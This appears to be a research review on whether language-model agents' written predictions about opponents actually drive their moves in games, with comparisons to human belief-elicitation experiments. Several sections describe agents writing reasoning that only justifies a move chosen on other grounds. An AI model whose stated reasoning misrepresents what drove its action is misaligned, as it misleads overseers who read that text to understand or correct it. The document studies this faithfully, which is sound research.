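# Whether the opponent models that language-model agents write down determine their moves

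## What would it mean for a written opponent model to drive a move?

Researchers have had large language models play poker, bargaining games and the two-choice games found in economics textbooks. In most of these games a good move depends on what the other player does, so many researchers ask the language model to write down what it expects of that player, either just before it moves or in answer to a separate question. This written description is called an *opponent model*, whether the other player is a rival or a partner. It may include the other player's type, beliefs or likely next move.

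An opponent model written next to a move may not have caused the move, though readers will tend to assume it did. Whether it did is important to people who read such text to find out why a system acted as it did, and to people who hope to improve the system's play by correcting the text.

### One prediction and one move

Suppose a model has played ten rounds with the same partner, who cooperated in six of them, including the last. The model writes "the other player will probably cooperate", puts the probability at 0.6, and picks a move called A.

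An *agent* is a language model that receives a situation, writes text and chooses an action, often over many rounds. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), who scored three mid-sized models at poker and similar games in *Instrumenting Failure*, count the prompts and the program that picks the move out of the text as part of the agent. On that view, a new prompt makes a new agent, even when the model stays the same. A *scaffold* is a prompt or program that makes the agent go through set steps, such as predicting the opponent before acting. An agent's *stated belief* is the opponent model it writes out, which can be a sentence, a label or a probability. A probability is the easiest form to work with because it gives a belief over moves, such as 0.6 on cooperation and 0.4 on the alternative.

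Now add payoffs. Move A pays 6 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. Move B pays 2 whatever the partner does. The expected payoff of a move is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then:

- Move A: 6 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 6p
- Move B: 2 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2

The *best response* is the move with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the opponent will do. A is the best response when its expected payoff, 6p, exceeds 2, which happens when p is above 1/3. The *decision threshold* is the probability at which the best response switches from one move to the other, here 1/3. A stated belief of 0.6 supports A, which then has an expected payoff of 3.6, compared with 2 for the other move.

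The best move depends only on which side of the threshold the agent's belief falls. Beliefs of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.95 all support A, so an agent can be badly wrong about its partner and still choose well. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) makes this point about repeated hide-and-seek, where the seeker gains a point for matching the other player's choice and loses one for missing it, so the threshold is 0.5.

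An agent can also match a stated belief without using it. For example, an agent that always plays A will match every stated belief above 1/3. Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-optimal player would vary its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the model always chose the same action.

Many opponent models contain something other than beliefs about the opponent's moves, such as a note that the opponent is cautious or a guess at a hidden card. Working out a best response from these takes extra assumptions about how a cautious player behaves or how the rest of the hand will go.

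### Four ways to get the same transcript

At least four causal structures could have produced the prediction of 0.6 followed by move A.

1. The chain: the history shapes the text and the text shapes the move. The agent counts six cooperations in ten rounds, writes 0.6, compares 3.6 with 2 and picks A.
2. The common cause: the history shapes the text and the move separately. The 0.6 comes from the count, while A comes from a habit of repeating whatever paid off in the last round.
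3. The justification: the agent settles on the move first and the text defends it. Perhaps the prompt listed A first, or training left a leaning towards moves that look cooperative. The prediction then makes A look sensible.
4. The mixture: the text and the history both contribute. The record of payoffs already favours A, and the written 0.6 adds some weight.

A reader who takes the prediction as the reason for the move is assuming the chain. If the prediction and the move only share a common cause, or the prediction only justifies the move, the agent would still have played A had it written a different prediction.

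This classification follows work on arithmetic and logic problems. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a language model's work into the instruction, the reasoning text and the answer, and asked which of the first two affects the answer. Their chain is the same as the one above, and their "full connection" is the mixture. Their common cause covers both the common cause above and the justification, and they describe a model in that condition as explaining an answer it already holds instead of reasoning its way to one. They add a pattern called isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the reasoning text affects the answer. In a game, the agent that always plays A is a fair example.

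The same model can fall under different patterns in different tasks. When Bao and colleagues put wrong digits into GPT-3.5's reasoning on addition problems, accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 76.4%, so the written sums had little effect on the answers. A false hint in the instruction cut accuracy to 22.8%. On school word problems, corrupting the reasoning in the same way took accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the false hint made no real difference. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran similar tests on newer reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brought models closer to the chain pattern. They still expect most real behaviour to be a mixture of reasoning and explaining. None of these tests involved games. An addition problem has one right answer and a known procedure for reaching it, while a move in a game can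 rest on a habit, a calculation or a preference for safety, so a move may more easily differ from what the text implies.

A careful reader mostly can't tell the four structures apart from the transcript. Bao and colleagues note that a disconnection between reasoning and answer is hard to spot until the two contradict each other. If the agent wrote 0.6 and then played B, that would count against a simple chain from forecast to best response, although an agent that dislikes risk might take the sure 2 on purpose. If it wrote 0.6 and played A, all four structures remain possible. An experimenter can distinguish them by rewriting the sentence that contains the forecast, leaving the rest of the input alone, and observing the move.

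A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend on everything before it, so a prediction written before the move can influence that move. But the order alone doesn't show that it does. Xie and colleagues, whose own scaffold puts the prediction first, write that "ordering alone is not a causal intervention on the model's internal decision".

### Where the agent writes the belief

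Some stated beliefs could not have influenced the move, because the model that chose it never had them in its input. Knowing where the agent wrote a belief helps identify these cases.

The simplest place for the written opponent model is in the same output as the move, before it. The scaffold of Xie and colleagues asks in one response for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action, the best action in reply, and the final action, in that order. The agent can see each field when it writes the next, so the opponent model can influence the move, but the other three structures are also possible.

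An opponent model can also be written in reply to a separate query that is kept out of the acting model's context. Kingston and colleagues first ask for the action. In a second call, they give the model the same situation and memory, without the action, and ask what it believes about the opponent's hidden state. Neither answer can affect the other, so a belief collected this way cannot have driven the move. If the two agree, the agreement must come from something that influenced both. If they disagree, Kingston and colleagues point out, the agent may have ignored the stated belief when it acted or followed a different one that it never wrote down. Researchers can look for unwritten beliefs in a model's internal activations, though *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) warns that information decodable there does not necessarily govern behaviour.

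The third place an agent can write down an opponent model is a stored profile. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), poker agents keep a file on each opponent, with numerical scores for a fixed set of traits, a short summary of playing style and a note on the evidence for recent changes. The agent updates the file as hands go by, and the scaffold includes it in the agent's input at every decision. A profile like this can influence many moves, and a mistake in it can last for many rounds. Because the agent wrote the profile before the current decision, it is hard to see the profile as an excuse invented for that move. But the agent also sees its cards and the betting, and it may play from those instead.

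A prediction made in a separate query can affect the move only if it is fed back into the agent's prompt. In one prompt from *Position* (2024), a paper arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken, the question about the move begins "Given that you predict the other player will choose Option J", using the model's own prediction from an earlier call. *SOM* (2026), a scaffold, similarly gives the acting model a line of "expert predictions" about the opponents' actions and tells it to plan its next step accordingly. The prediction also comes with an instruction to use it, so a move that follows the prediction may show that the agent does as it is told and reveal little about how it would decide unprompted.

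An opponent model also can't have driven a move that was chosen before the model was written. A prompt in *EpiAgent* (2026) shows the agent the action it has already chosen, along with its latest belief about the opponent, and asks for the opponent's most likely reply. That forecast can't have shaped the chosen action, though the earlier belief might have.

### How the question arose

The practice of asking for a prediction before a move goes back to 2023, when two groups found that it improved play. Both used models that are long out of date, so their work is now of interest mainly for how it set up the problem.

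Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, gave models worked examples of reasoning about simple games, with steps for searching through possible moves, valuing outcomes and, where something was hidden, forming a belief about it. In one game, a player called Bob can see which of two states the world is in, and his partner Gopher can see only what Bob does. In the belief step, Gopher works out what Bob's action would have earned him in each state and infers that the true state is probably the one in which that action makes the most sense. Gopher then picks the best response. The model chose correctly in 14 of 15 such games with the belief step and 7 of 15 without it. In a related test, where the opponent sent messages that might be dishonest, the scores were 50 out of 50 with the step and 33 out of 50 without. When the agent bargained with 11 human volunteers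 over hats, books and balls, its average reward was 7.6 with the step and 6.7 without.

These differences are large, though the samples are small, but the comparison cannot show that the beliefs caused them. Removing the belief step takes away the conclusion about the hidden state along with the list of states, the payoff calculations for each one and a good deal of text in which the model could compute something useful. Removing other steps hurt as well. When Gandhi and colleagues left out the search step, accuracy on ordinary two-by-two games with nothing hidden fell from 35 out of 35 to 23 out of 35. In the Bob and Gopher game, some information about the hidden state has to reach the move if the agent is to beat guesswork, which is a point in favour of the beliefs, but that information need not come through the written sentence.

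*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reported the other early result. GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each has a different favourite. GPT-4 earned 10 points for matching on its own favourite, 7 for matching on its partner's, and nothing for failing to match. The partner alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite and so matched only half the time.

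When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice, it got the alternation right from round 5 onwards. As in the first example, the best move depends on q, the probability that the partner picks GPT-4's favourite. That option is worth 10q and the other is worth 7(1 − q), so GPT-4 should choose its favourite only if q is above 7/17, or about 0.41. An agent confident that the partner is about to pick the other option should therefore switch and collect 7, but GPT-4 stayed with its favourite and got zero.

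Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate, from round 6 in the 2023 version of the paper and from round 5 in the 2025 journal version. In the journal version, they call this method "social chain-of-thought" and also test it with 195 people. Those who played the Battle of the Sexes with the predict-first GPT-4 scored higher than those who played with the ordinary one, but there was no detectable difference in scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

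This is better evidence for the chain than the missing belief step is, because GPT-4 could make the forecast all along, but its moves began to reflect it only once it had to write it down first. Still, the new prompt changed more than one thing. The ordinary agent answered with a single token, while the new one also had to imagine possible actions and their outcomes. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection scores more whatever the partner does (10 against 8, or 5 against 0), so there is no decision threshold and no forecast should change the best response. Yet joint cooperation between people and GPT-4 rose slightly with the predict-first prompt. This proves little, since players in a repeated game can have good reasons to cooperate, but it may be a sign that being asked about the other player changes behaviour by some route other than the forecast.

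Neither group tested whether giving the agent a wrong prediction in the same format would lead it to a wrong move. Later results make it harder to assume that the prediction step helps, or that any benefit comes from good forecasts. Xie and colleagues compared predict-then-act output with choosing an action alone in 50-round matches of hide-and-seek. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points more per match with predict-then-act output as the hider, with no clear difference as the seeker. The older Qwen2.5-32B faced a much simpler opponent, which repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. With predict-then-act output, it scored 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider, though its two sets of runs may also have differed in prompt wording.

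## How often do agents play the best response to their own prediction?

If an agent's written prediction drives its move, the move should usually be the best response to that prediction. Researchers have counted how often it is, and the rates range from no better than a random player's to 100%. Newer models tend to score higher, but the rate also depends on how researchers ask for the prediction and extract it from the text.

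*Belief-action consistency* is the share of decisions in which the agent's move is a best response to its own stated belief, whether or not that belief is right. For example, an agent that wrongly expects its partner to cooperate is consistent if it plays the best response to cooperation.

### Scoring a move against a belief

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) score two kinds of stated belief. One is a point prediction, a single move that the agent expects from its opponent. The agent is consistent if no other move would give it a higher payoff against that prediction than the move it chose. In one of their games, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70. A player receives the number it names, plus 24 if that is exactly 2 below the other player's number, or plus 8 if it is exactly 1 below. An agent that expects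 the other player to name 60 would get 82 by naming 58, 67 by naming 59 and 70 by naming 70, so only 58 is consistent.

The other kind of belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's moves. A move is then consistent if it has the highest expected payoff under that distribution.

These rules can disagree about the same move. In the earlier game, A yields 6 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, while B always yields 2. Suppose the agent assigns cooperation a probability of 0.4 and plays A. A is the best response to the full distribution, with an expected payoff of 2.4 compared with 2 for B. But the partner's most likely move is not to cooperate, and B is the better response to that move, by 2 to 0. A researcher who asks the agent only for the most likely move would therefore mark A as a mistake.

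Zhang and Sarkar let their agents reason in free text and use another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a judge to identify the belief in that text. The judge reads the rules and the reasoning, reports the belief, and copies out the words that support it. It doesn't see the submitted move, so it can't simply pick a belief to match it, although the reasoning often mentions the planned move anyway.

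A judge can also misread a text in which the agent considers several predictions before settling on one. When the agent hedges, the scorer has to turn words such as "probably" into weights, and near a decision threshold a small change in the weights reverses the score. The judge also comes from the same family as one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some trials contain no belief that the scorer can use. Zhang and Sarkar point out that confused reasoning is harder to read and more often wrong, so leaving these trials out inflates the measured agreement.

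### Right replies to wrong beliefs

Zhang and Sarkar designed their games to reveal how many steps of reasoning lie behind a move. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player ignores everyone else, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. In the number game, level 0 names 70 and each higher level names 2 less, down to 50 at level 10. An agent that expects 60, the level-5 number, should name 58, the level-6 number. The researchers can therefore infer an agent's level from its prediction and again from its move, and check whether the two match.

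Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. Besides the number game, the models played a five-player version of it, an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a game about dividing a prize of 20. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the predicted and played levels were almost the same at every depth. Zhang and Sarkar present this result as curves and don't give one overall rate.

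Agents that played the best response to their own prediction didn't always play well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the correct number in only 49% of these trials in the number game, though it was within one level in 99%. Against opponents that reasoned more deeply, it tended to stop reasoning one step early, so it played the best response to an opponent one level shallower than the real one.

In other trials, the researchers removed the description and let the agent look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, generated with some randomness. When the moves were very noisy, the predicted and played levels didn't correspond at any depth. When they were less noisy, the levels corresponded except at the two ends of the range. In the number game, the models identified the deepest opponent almost exactly. That opponent's usual number is 52, so the best reply to a point prediction is 50, but the models named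 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 move, but the choice may have been sensible. Naming 50 earns 74 if the opponent names 52 and almost always 50 if it doesn't, while naming 70 earns 70 for certain. So 50 is the better choice only if the agent is at least 83% sure of 52. Under the formula that generated the histories, this opponent names 52 about 76% of the time, which gives 50 an expected payoff of about 68. A scorer who works from a single predicted number will count an agent as inconsistent if it allows for the randomness in the opponent's choices.

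### Agreement by luck

A random move will sometimes be the best response to a stated belief, especially in games with few moves. Kingston and colleagues therefore compared each model's rate with the rate for random moves. They asked for the belief in a separate query, and all three of their models date from 2024. The table gives their results, with the random rate in brackets, for Kuhn poker, which uses three cards; Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and more betting; and Liar's Dice, in which players bid on all the dice but see only some of them.

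| Model | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63% (50%) | 62% (47%) | 44% (14%) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67% (50%) | 55% (48%) | 18% (11%) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 52% (50%) | 58% (46%) | 9% (13%) |

Qwen2.5-14B plays the best response to its own prediction more often than chance in all three games, most clearly in Liar's Dice, where a random bid is rarely the best response. Mistral Nemo's 55% in Leduc poker and OLMo 2's result in Kuhn poker are weaker evidence, because in those games each model always made the same move when it had the same choices. When Kingston and colleagues kept only the combinations of game and opponent in which the model's move mostly did vary with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it.

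Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the prompts. Kingston and colleagues asked for beliefs about an opponent that nobody can exploit, but didn't describe the opponent when they asked for the move, so the model's stated beliefs and its move may have been about two different opponents.

A newer model that gave its prediction and move together did much better. In a test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4, from early 2026, reported a probability for the opponent's next move in hide-and-seek and chose its own move. It played the best response to its prediction in all 54 valid answers under each of three prompt formats. Those answers come from only six short matches, and stronger models came out in the second half of 2026.

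### Where the mismatch arises

Agents often write a conclusion between the prediction and the move, such as "the best action is to hide on the left". When the move isn't the best response to the prediction, researchers can use this conclusion to check whether it doesn't follow from the prediction or the agent didn't act on it.

Xie and colleagues report how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, named the best response to its own prediction and how often it then played the action it had named. It played the named action in all 2,000 decisions. But that action was the best response to its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as the seeker, compared with 959 of 1,000 as the hider. Since the seeker aims to match the opponent's move and the hider aims to differ from it, the model named the opposite of its predicted move about 600 times as the seeker and 959 times as the hider. It seems to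 have leaned towards the opposite move in both roles, which is correct only for the hider. If so, its 96% score as the hider is weak evidence that it can work out a best response.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found the same pattern in Texas Hold'em poker. The agents in this study weigh their *equity*, roughly their chance of winning the hand, against the *pot odds*, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in. This reasoning isn't quite an opponent model, because equity depends on the other players' cards but the agents didn't have to write down what they thought those cards were.

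When agents wrote their decision on a separate line, their action contradicted it in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) and none for DeepSeek-v4-pro (2026). Wang also searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and found mismatch rates of 26%, 22% and 33% respectively, mainly because agents mention moves that they later reject. Extracting beliefs carelessly from prose could therefore make a consistent agent look inconsistent.

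The step from reasoning to conclusion was much less reliable. Wang tested this only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. In 61% of 791 decisions, it chose the correct action under the rule. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the agent stated the rule and reasonable inputs, then broke the rule. Another 19% came from badly wrong equity estimates, and the rest were close decisions. In one hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and correctly worked out that it should raise above 0.30, but it called because 0.42 was "not significantly above" the limit.

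In 97% of the cases where the agent broke its own rule, the rule called for a raise and the agent did something more passive. These errors are too lopsided to be arithmetic mistakes. Playing more passively may not be bad poker, since the rule is crude and ignores what an opponent's bets reveal. But the pattern suggests that something other than the written calculation, perhaps a general caution, influenced the move.

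Putting the rule in the prompt didn't help much either. Agents with the rule followed it in 49% to 55% of decisions, and never more often than all the other agents using the same model. This was a weak test because they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Still, Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with the rule and written reasoning as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at 61% each.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

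Other researchers judge the response by the points it earns. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and intentions to others and to use them to predict or respond. In *Position*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what a partner will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that partner. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret, the number of points per round by which the agent falls short of the best possible play.

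The games were rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, each played over 100 rounds. Some partners always repeated a single move, and others reacted to the agent's moves in the style of tit-for-tat. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a random player has a regret of 1 against a partner that always makes the same move. The table shows how three models did against such partners, alongside a simple learning program that keeps a table of past results.

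| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 |
| Learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 |

In this game, we can use regret to calculate the minimum share of rounds in which an agent didn't play the best response to its own prediction. A win adds nothing to regret, a tie adds 1 and a loss adds 2. Mixtral's regret therefore means it failed to win at least 27% of its rounds, though it mispredicted only about 3% of them. So in at least 24% of rounds, it predicted its partner's move correctly but didn't play the winning reply. It would have had very little regret if it had always played the best response to its predictions.

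The researchers normally asked for the prediction after the move, so it could not influence that move. When they instead told Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, which move its partner was about to make, the model's regret was still 0.238 in rock-paper-scissors, 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.839 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learning program had lower regret in all three games (0.083, 0.211 and 0.086) without being told the partner's move. Poor prediction therefore can't be the main reason for Llama's poor play.

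DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the opposite problem. Its regret of 0.074 means that it won at least 92% of rounds, though it predicted the partner correctly in only 64%. In more than a quarter of rounds it made the winning move although a different move was the best response to its separately stated prediction, so that prediction didn't produce the move. Against tit-for-tat partners, its regret was lower than the learning program's in the Battle of the Sexes (0.045 compared with 0.468) but higher in rock-paper-scissors (0.906 compared with 0.224).

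Riemer and colleagues answer several objections to their view that functional theory of mind is what matters. One is that game theory recommends mixing the three moves evenly in rock-paper-scissors, which is roughly what many of the models did. They reply that even mixing protects against the best possible opponent, but real partners often play far less well. This is a fair reply if the partner has played rock 50 times in a row, but a weaker one if the partner might be setting a trap. Another objection is that prediction alone is enough when a person makes the final decision. Riemer and colleagues accept this for some uses, but argue that people would usually still want a recommended action.

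A third objection is that further training would easily fix the problem in such small games. They agree but reply that companies don't usually retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt from the conversation. They also draw on research about forecasting for decisions, where some errors matter much more than others.

### Predictions about a character the model plays

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated beliefs with their behaviour when they play made-up people in the trust game. In this game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount triples on the way, and the other player chooses how much to return. The stated beliefs are about the people sending the money, not about an opponent. For example, the researchers asked a model which age groups would send the most, then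 had it play 50 characters and compared its predicted ranking with the ranking from the game.

A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among three models from 2024, the typical correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B and from 0.00 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on how the researchers asked. For Llama 3.1 70B, it stayed close to 0.50. Explaining the game before asking for the beliefs didn't reliably help. These numbers are rough because many of the rankings had only three or four items, so swapping two items changes the correlation a lot.

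Mannekote and colleagues also put the model's own stated beliefs into the role-playing prompt. The correlation between beliefs and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the prompt contained slightly altered beliefs instead, all three models' behaviour matched those beliefs less well than it had matched the original ones when the prompt contained no beliefs. In games of several rounds, the models also forecast how much their character would send, and their errors mostly grew the further ahead they forecast.

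The model is predicting its own behaviour, so there is no best response to score. But the results make it harder to assume that a model's prediction of how someone will act determines its moves against that person.

### Why consistency can't show influence

Even a perfect consistency rate wouldn't show that the prediction affected the move. In the earlier game, A yields 6 if the partner cooperates and B always yields 2, so A is the best response when the probability of cooperation is above 1/3. Suppose the partner repeatedly cooperates for ten rounds and then refuses for ten. Before each move, the agent writes down how often the partner cooperated in the last three rounds. It ignores that number when it moves, and plays A if the partner cooperated in the last round and B if not. Its move is a best response to its stated belief in 19 of every 20 rounds. The exception is the round after the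 partner first refuses in each cycle, when the written belief is still 2/3 but the agent has already switched to B.

In these games, the history of play influences both the agent's belief and its move. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a model's belief as a hidden quantity that each of its outputs reflects with some noise. If that is right, predictions and moves could agree closely without either affecting the other.

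Predictions written to justify a move can produce even higher consistency. For example, an agent that always plays A, and always writes a probability above 1/3 to defend it, is 100% consistent.

Low consistency doesn't rule out influence either. In each of these cases the agent's beliefs affect its move, but a scorer who looks only at its own payoff in the current round will often mark it as inconsistent:

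- Noise. The agent plays A 70% of the time when its stated belief is above 1/3 and 30% of the time when it is below. It is only 70% consistent, yet the belief changes the chance of A by 40 percentage points.
- Risk. The agent cares about the square root of its payoff, so that the first few points matter most. Its own threshold is then about 0.58 instead of 1/3. It plays B at a belief of 0.5 and A at 0.6, and only the A counts as consistent.
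- Concern for the partner. Suppose B also gives the partner 3 points and A gives it nothing. An agent that values the partner's points as much as its own compares 6p with 5, and plays B unless p is above 5/6.
- Planning. The agent puts the chance of cooperation at 0.2 but believes that playing A now will raise it to 0.8 in the next round, which is the last. Playing A twice is worth 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 points, while playing B twice is worth 4. The scorer sees a belief of 0.2 followed by A, and counts an error.

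## Do people act on the beliefs they state about other players?

Economists have asked people for their beliefs about other players since at least 1990. In a typical experiment, students play simple games for money and say what they expect the other player to do. The researchers check whether each move is a best response to that prediction. Often it isn't, though there is also evidence that people's beliefs affect their moves.

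### Paying for honest predictions

People may not think hard about a prediction if nothing depends on it, so experimenters often pay for accurate ones. A badly designed payment can encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a player thinks her opponent will choose red with probability 0.7, and she earns 10 cents times the probability she gave to the move the opponent makes. If she reports 0.7, she can expect 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 cents. If she reports 1, she can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents.

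The *quadratic scoring rule* removes this incentive. In the version used by Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, a player starts each round with 10 cents and loses 10 × (1 − r)² cents, where r is the probability she gave to the opponent's actual move. The player who believes 0.7 can then expect:

- 7.9 cents if she reports 0.7
- 7.5 cents if she reports 0.5
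- 7 cents if she reports 1

A player whose true belief is 0.7 earns less on average by reporting anything else. But the differences are small, and a player who dislikes risk may prefer to report 0.5, which pays 7.5 cents whatever happens. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) describes a newer method that avoids this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. Players prefer a better chance of the prize no matter how much they dislike risk.

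Players who are paid for both their move and their prediction can also use the prediction as insurance. If two players win only by choosing the same option, one can choose A, predict that the other will choose B, and earn something either way. Schotter and Trevino report an experiment by Blanco and colleagues in which about a third of players hedged this way when they were paid for both tasks, compared with about one in six when only one task counted toward their pay. Hedging makes players' moves look inconsistent with their beliefs even if they know exactly what they believe.

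### How often people play the best response

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-player games with three moves for each player. On average, the players did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Players choosing at random would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

According to the 2004 version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, people also seemed to think more about their opponent's incentives when they made predictions than when they played. For example, a player might predict that the opponent will avoid an unprofitable move, but then choose her own move as if the opponent were picking at random. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain this difference. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allows for random errors in both tasks, and still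 rejected the hypothesis that people used the same beliefs in both.

Pedro Rey-Biel found more consistency in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (2005). His 80 students played ten games, also with three moves each, and 73% of their moves were best responses to their stated beliefs. The mistakes mostly cost little, since players lost about 30p per game on average, judged by those beliefs, while the worst possible moves would have lost them about £3.

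Rey-Biel suggests several reasons for the difference. In his games the two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so nobody could increase the total by giving up money, and a player could help the other only by giving up the same amount. He also used small payoffs in pounds, with no conversion from points to money. And he asked how many of ten opponents would choose each move, which people may find easier than giving a probability for one opponent. Because he changed all of these at once, his experiment can't show which mattered.

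Later results suggest that the fixed total explains little of the gap. In Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (2009), players best-responded to their stated beliefs 67% of the time across ten games. According to Schotter and Trevino, the rate was 69% in games where the players' total payoff was fixed and 65% in games where it varied.

*Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2019) also stated payoffs in pounds and asked about ten opponents, but only 54% of moves were best responses, so this way of asking doesn't guarantee high consistency. The choice of games may matter more. In eight of Rey-Biel's constant-sum games, players could find the solution by repeatedly ruling out moves that were worse than another move no matter what the opponent did. In the two games where this was impossible,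 only about half of the moves were best responses.

Alempaki and colleagues gave people a procedure much like an agent scaffold. Before each move, 100 participants ranked the possible pairs of payoffs and predicted what their opponents would do, then chose with both answers still on the screen. Another 94 people chose without these steps, and their moves were no different overall. Judging best responses by each person's own ranking of the outcomes, rather than by just the money they would receive, raised the best-response rate only from 54% to 57%, so concern for the other player explains a small part of the mismatch between predictions and moves.

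Wolff and Folli collected rates at which people acted on their stated beliefs from seven earlier studies, including those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, Rey-Biel, and Nyarko and Schotter, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*. The table groups these rates by the number of moves each player had and includes the rate expected from random moves.

| Moves per player | Best-response rates | Random moves |
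|---|---|---|
| Two | 57%, 75% and 89% | 50% |
| Three | 52% to 69% | 33% |
| Four | 56% | 25% |

The 57% for two moves is barely better than chance, while the 56% for four moves is more than twice the random rate.

### Beliefs that change from one minute to the next

Wolff and Folli think consistency is low because people are often unsure what they believe. Someone asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads will say 0.5 every time. The same person might give a team a 0.6 chance of winning a football match now and a 0.4 chance later, without having learned anything in between.

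In one model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one at random whenever she needs it. She uses one draw to choose her move and another to answer the experimenter. Suppose there are two moves, and each draw has a probability e of falling on the opposite side of the decision threshold from her average belief. Her move matches her stated belief if both draws fall on the same side, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If e is 0.2, that comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A researcher would therefore find her move consistent with her stated belief only 68% of the time, even though she bases every move on a belief.

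In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people repeatedly chose one of four boxes and won €7 if they avoided the box chosen by a random participant in an earlier experiment. Their best response was therefore the box they thought that participant was least likely to have chosen. When their stated beliefs implied a single best box, they chose it 68.4% of the time. Showing people more of the earlier choices, even all 360, made no difference overall to how often they acted on their beliefs, though Wolff and Folli had expected it to make them more consistent.

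The proposed explanation is that data that agree with a person's first guess make her surer of it, while data that contradict it can leave her undecided. When the stated belief and the data agreed on the least popular box, the fitted best-response rate rose from about 74% with very little data to 81% with all of it. When they disagreed, the rate fell from about 62% to 47%.

One weakness of this comparison is that a single odd answer to the belief question can both put a decision in the second group and make it look inconsistent. In a more direct follow-up test, Wolff and Folli asked people for the same belief twice, with a seven-second pause and no new information in between, and people often gave two different answers.

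In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results, though, people's predictions showed deeper thinking than their moves. That is hard to explain if people drew both at random from the same range of beliefs. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, and some comes from people approaching the two tasks differently.

### When asking for a belief changes the move

Asking people for a prediction may also change how they play. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) tested this in a game that pairs of players repeated 36 times. The first player chose up or down, and the second chose left or right. The first player won $3.80 if the choices were up and left, 20 cents if they were down and right, and nothing otherwise. Up was therefore her best choice if she thought the probability of left was above 1/20. The second player could win only 20 cents per round.

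Rutström and Wilcox compared three groups of players. The first was asked nothing about beliefs. The second named the partner's most likely move before each round, with no reward for being right. The third gave probabilities and was paid under a quadratic scoring rule. Paying for probabilities changed how people played, but only for the player with the lopsided payoffs. In the 2009 journal version, they add that this effect appeared only in the early rounds and that the simple unpaid question did not change play in this way.

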